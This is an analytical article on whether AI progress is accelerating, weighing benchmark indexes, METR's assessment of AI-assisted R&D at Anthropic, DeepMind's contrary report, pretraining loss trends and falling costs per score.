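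Time horizons are measured in hours, a familiar unit, but the critic suspects that their exponential growth comes from how long people take to do the tasks. The time a person needs tends to multiply as tasks get harder. Someone might need five minutes for an easy problem, an hour for a harder one and 12 hours for one that is harder again by the same amount. If a model advanced through such tasks at a steady pace, its horizon would grow twelvefold at every step.

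The critic also points out that tests change as models do. Designers write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and after reasoning models arrived in 2024, many new benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which those models do best. Suppose a new model is 10 points better than the last at coding and 2 points better at writing. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 points. If the weight on coding then rises to 80%, the next model with the same gains raises the index by 8.4 points, and progress appears to be 40% faster.

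The critic found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Epoch's formula allows for this by estimating the steepness of each benchmark, but the estimates are correct only if the assumed curve is right. Similarly, about the shortest quarter of the tasks in METR's older suite are single steps from a separate collection, and growth speeds up at about the point where models have mastered them. The two best-known charts could therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 because the kind of test changes partway through each.

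This is a strong argument against reading a precise ratio off any one chart, but a weaker one for thinking the acceleration didn't happen, because the critic has shown only that a measurement fault could have made progress appear to accelerate. The critic prefers economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, which at least have a unit that people care about. But prices and revenue also depend on competition and on how quickly customers adopt the technology.

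### Do different measures agree?

One reply is that the acceleration appears in several measures and under many methods of analysis. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning tasks that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date. It judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted results up to six months beyond the data used to fit them.

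Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One filled in the days between record-setting releases, so that a developer who released models more often wouldn't appear to be progressing faster. The conclusions held in all four versions. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines usually fit the data best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others.

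WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions, and WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The critic takes the result as evidence against acceleration, since WeirdML is a single benchmark whose contents don't shift towards the models' strengths. Both explanations fit the result. The three measures that agree aren't fully independent, because all of them rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

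Comparing companies is another way to check whether an apparent acceleration comes from a fault in the scale. Such a fault should affect every developer's models at the same score, whatever the date. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The top score was about 135 when OpenAI's acceleration began, and Anthropic's best model scored near 150 when Anthropic's began.

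Anthropic's models gained quickly as they passed 135, rising from 134 in October 2024 to 142 in February 2025, but took seven months to gain the next five points. If the scale were stretched above 135, the faster pace should have continued. This is evidence against a simple fault in the scale, but there are too few models to be sure, and a changing mix of tests could favour different companies at different times.

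### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a twofold acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

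The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the ECI. According to the reference note *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few results link the public data to the internal benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't comparable with ECI scores. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 and divided that by the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

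| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range over other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

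Epoch's published scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best model scored 126.5 in February 2024, 146.9 in September 2025 and 174 in November 2026. The best score therefore rose by about 13 points a year in the first period and 24 in the second, a ratio of 1.9. The agreement with METR's figure is partly luck. The 90% interval for the February 2024 score runs from 122 to 129, which alone could put the ratio anywhere from 1.6 to 2.1. Ending the second period with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives a ratio of 1.7.

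#### A jump or a faster pace?

A one-off jump can look like a faster pace for a while. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and then rises by 23. If the developer found a single improvement worth 8 points, next year's gain will be 15 again, but if the pace has changed, it will be 23.

Anthropic's larger Mythos models, which first appeared in 2026, could have been such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but says the unreleased models that METR added to the graph rule it out. Adding these models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump combined with a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Comparing the averages of two periods can't show which explanation is right. Epoch AI lists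 the same weakness in its own method for detecting accelerations, which looks for a single break although real changes may be more gradual.

#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in the amount of computing used to train models isn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

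Even a perfect interval scale would show how fast models were improving, but not why. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's pace doubled because of large-scale training in reasoning, which had produced a similar doubling at OpenAI a year earlier, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. If that is right, Anthropic's pace should settle at its new level. If AI research assistance is instead the main cause, each better model should help build the next, and the pace should keep rising unless something else holds it back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

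Most of the evidence that might decide between these explanations is secret. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Readers can't check the estimates of progress in algorithms, the key intermediate measures or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for the 80% figure are also missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

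METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, so its judgement is more credible than a company's own statement. However, it worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

#### What depends on the number

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Brinsa reports that in August 2026 the company publicly described the boost AI gave its research as significant but less than a doubling. METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. No current index can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy with this kind of threshold needs a rule for estimates whose margins of error include it. METR's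 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

Small errors in the ratio also grow when forecasters build on it. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. The calculation treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each used to supply half the growth and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. If the computing for experiments stays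 fixed, labour must rise ninefold, the square of three.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of improvement in algorithms | Required speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 times |

Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates a speed-up of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff have informally reported, though people often misjudge how much time AI saves them. The calculation also assumes that equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. If they don't, the calculation squares the error in the spacing.

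### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

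DeepMind's report doesn't contradict METR's. Anthropic could have sped up while DeepMind didn't, as OpenAI had sped up a year before Anthropic. Anthropic and DeepMind also use different internal indexes, so the difference between DeepMind's steady trend and Anthropic's acceleration might partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Outsiders could test this by running old and new models from both companies on the same private set of tasks.

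A steady line is also compatible with a large contribution from AI. If ideas get harder to find, progress would slow unless researchers became more productive, and AI might be helping just enough to keep the old pace. This could reconcile the October report with a late November interview in The News International, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Estimating AI's contribution requires knowing how fast progress would have been without it, which the index doesn't show.

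### Prediction error

Some measures of progress have a natural unit. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text, a stage called pretraining. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Cutting the loss by 0.1 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.11, whatever the starting loss. Loss as a measure of prediction therefore has a true zero and equal steps.

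On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown if compute grew at a steady rate. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the loss above some minimum, a loss that starts 1.0 above the minimum falls by 0.20, then 0.16, then 0.13.

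Newer and easier benchmarks are unlikely to explain the acceleration in loss. But it amounts to a sevenfold acceleration in capability only if equal falls in loss are equal gains in ability, and there is little reason to expect that. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in April 2026, a rate of about 18 points a year, compared with the usual 14. Better pretraining may take months to reach released models, so later scores could rise faster, but so far the acceleration in ECI scores is much smaller than the acceleration in loss.

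Loss also doesn't measure gains from later stages of training, including the training in reasoning that seems to have caused the 2024 acceleration. Results on a company's own code may not hold for other text. If earlier models wrote some of that code, it may be unusually easy for later models to predict.

### The price of a fixed score

Another way to measure progress is to track the price of reaching a fixed score. Stewart reports that Epoch researchers David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years. At that rate, the cost falls to about 8% of its starting level in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). This is about four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries.

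Money has a true zero, so "half the price" has a clear meaning. Analysts also don't need to know how far apart scores of 75% and 85% are, because they track the price of reaching each score separately. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* gives the example of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This 750-fold drop is far larger than the average rate would produce, so the pace varies widely between tests and score levels.

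The method assumes that the same score means the same ability in a cheap new model as in the expensive old one. That assumption fails if the new model has memorised the questions or trained heavily on similar ones. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. The method also assumes that prices follow costs, but a company might sell below cost to win customers.

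Falling prices measure how quickly an existing ability becomes affordable, which can speed up or slow down regardless of how fast the best models are improving. A task that no model could do at any price last year has no earlier price to compare with, so price trends can include the most important advances only after they have happened.
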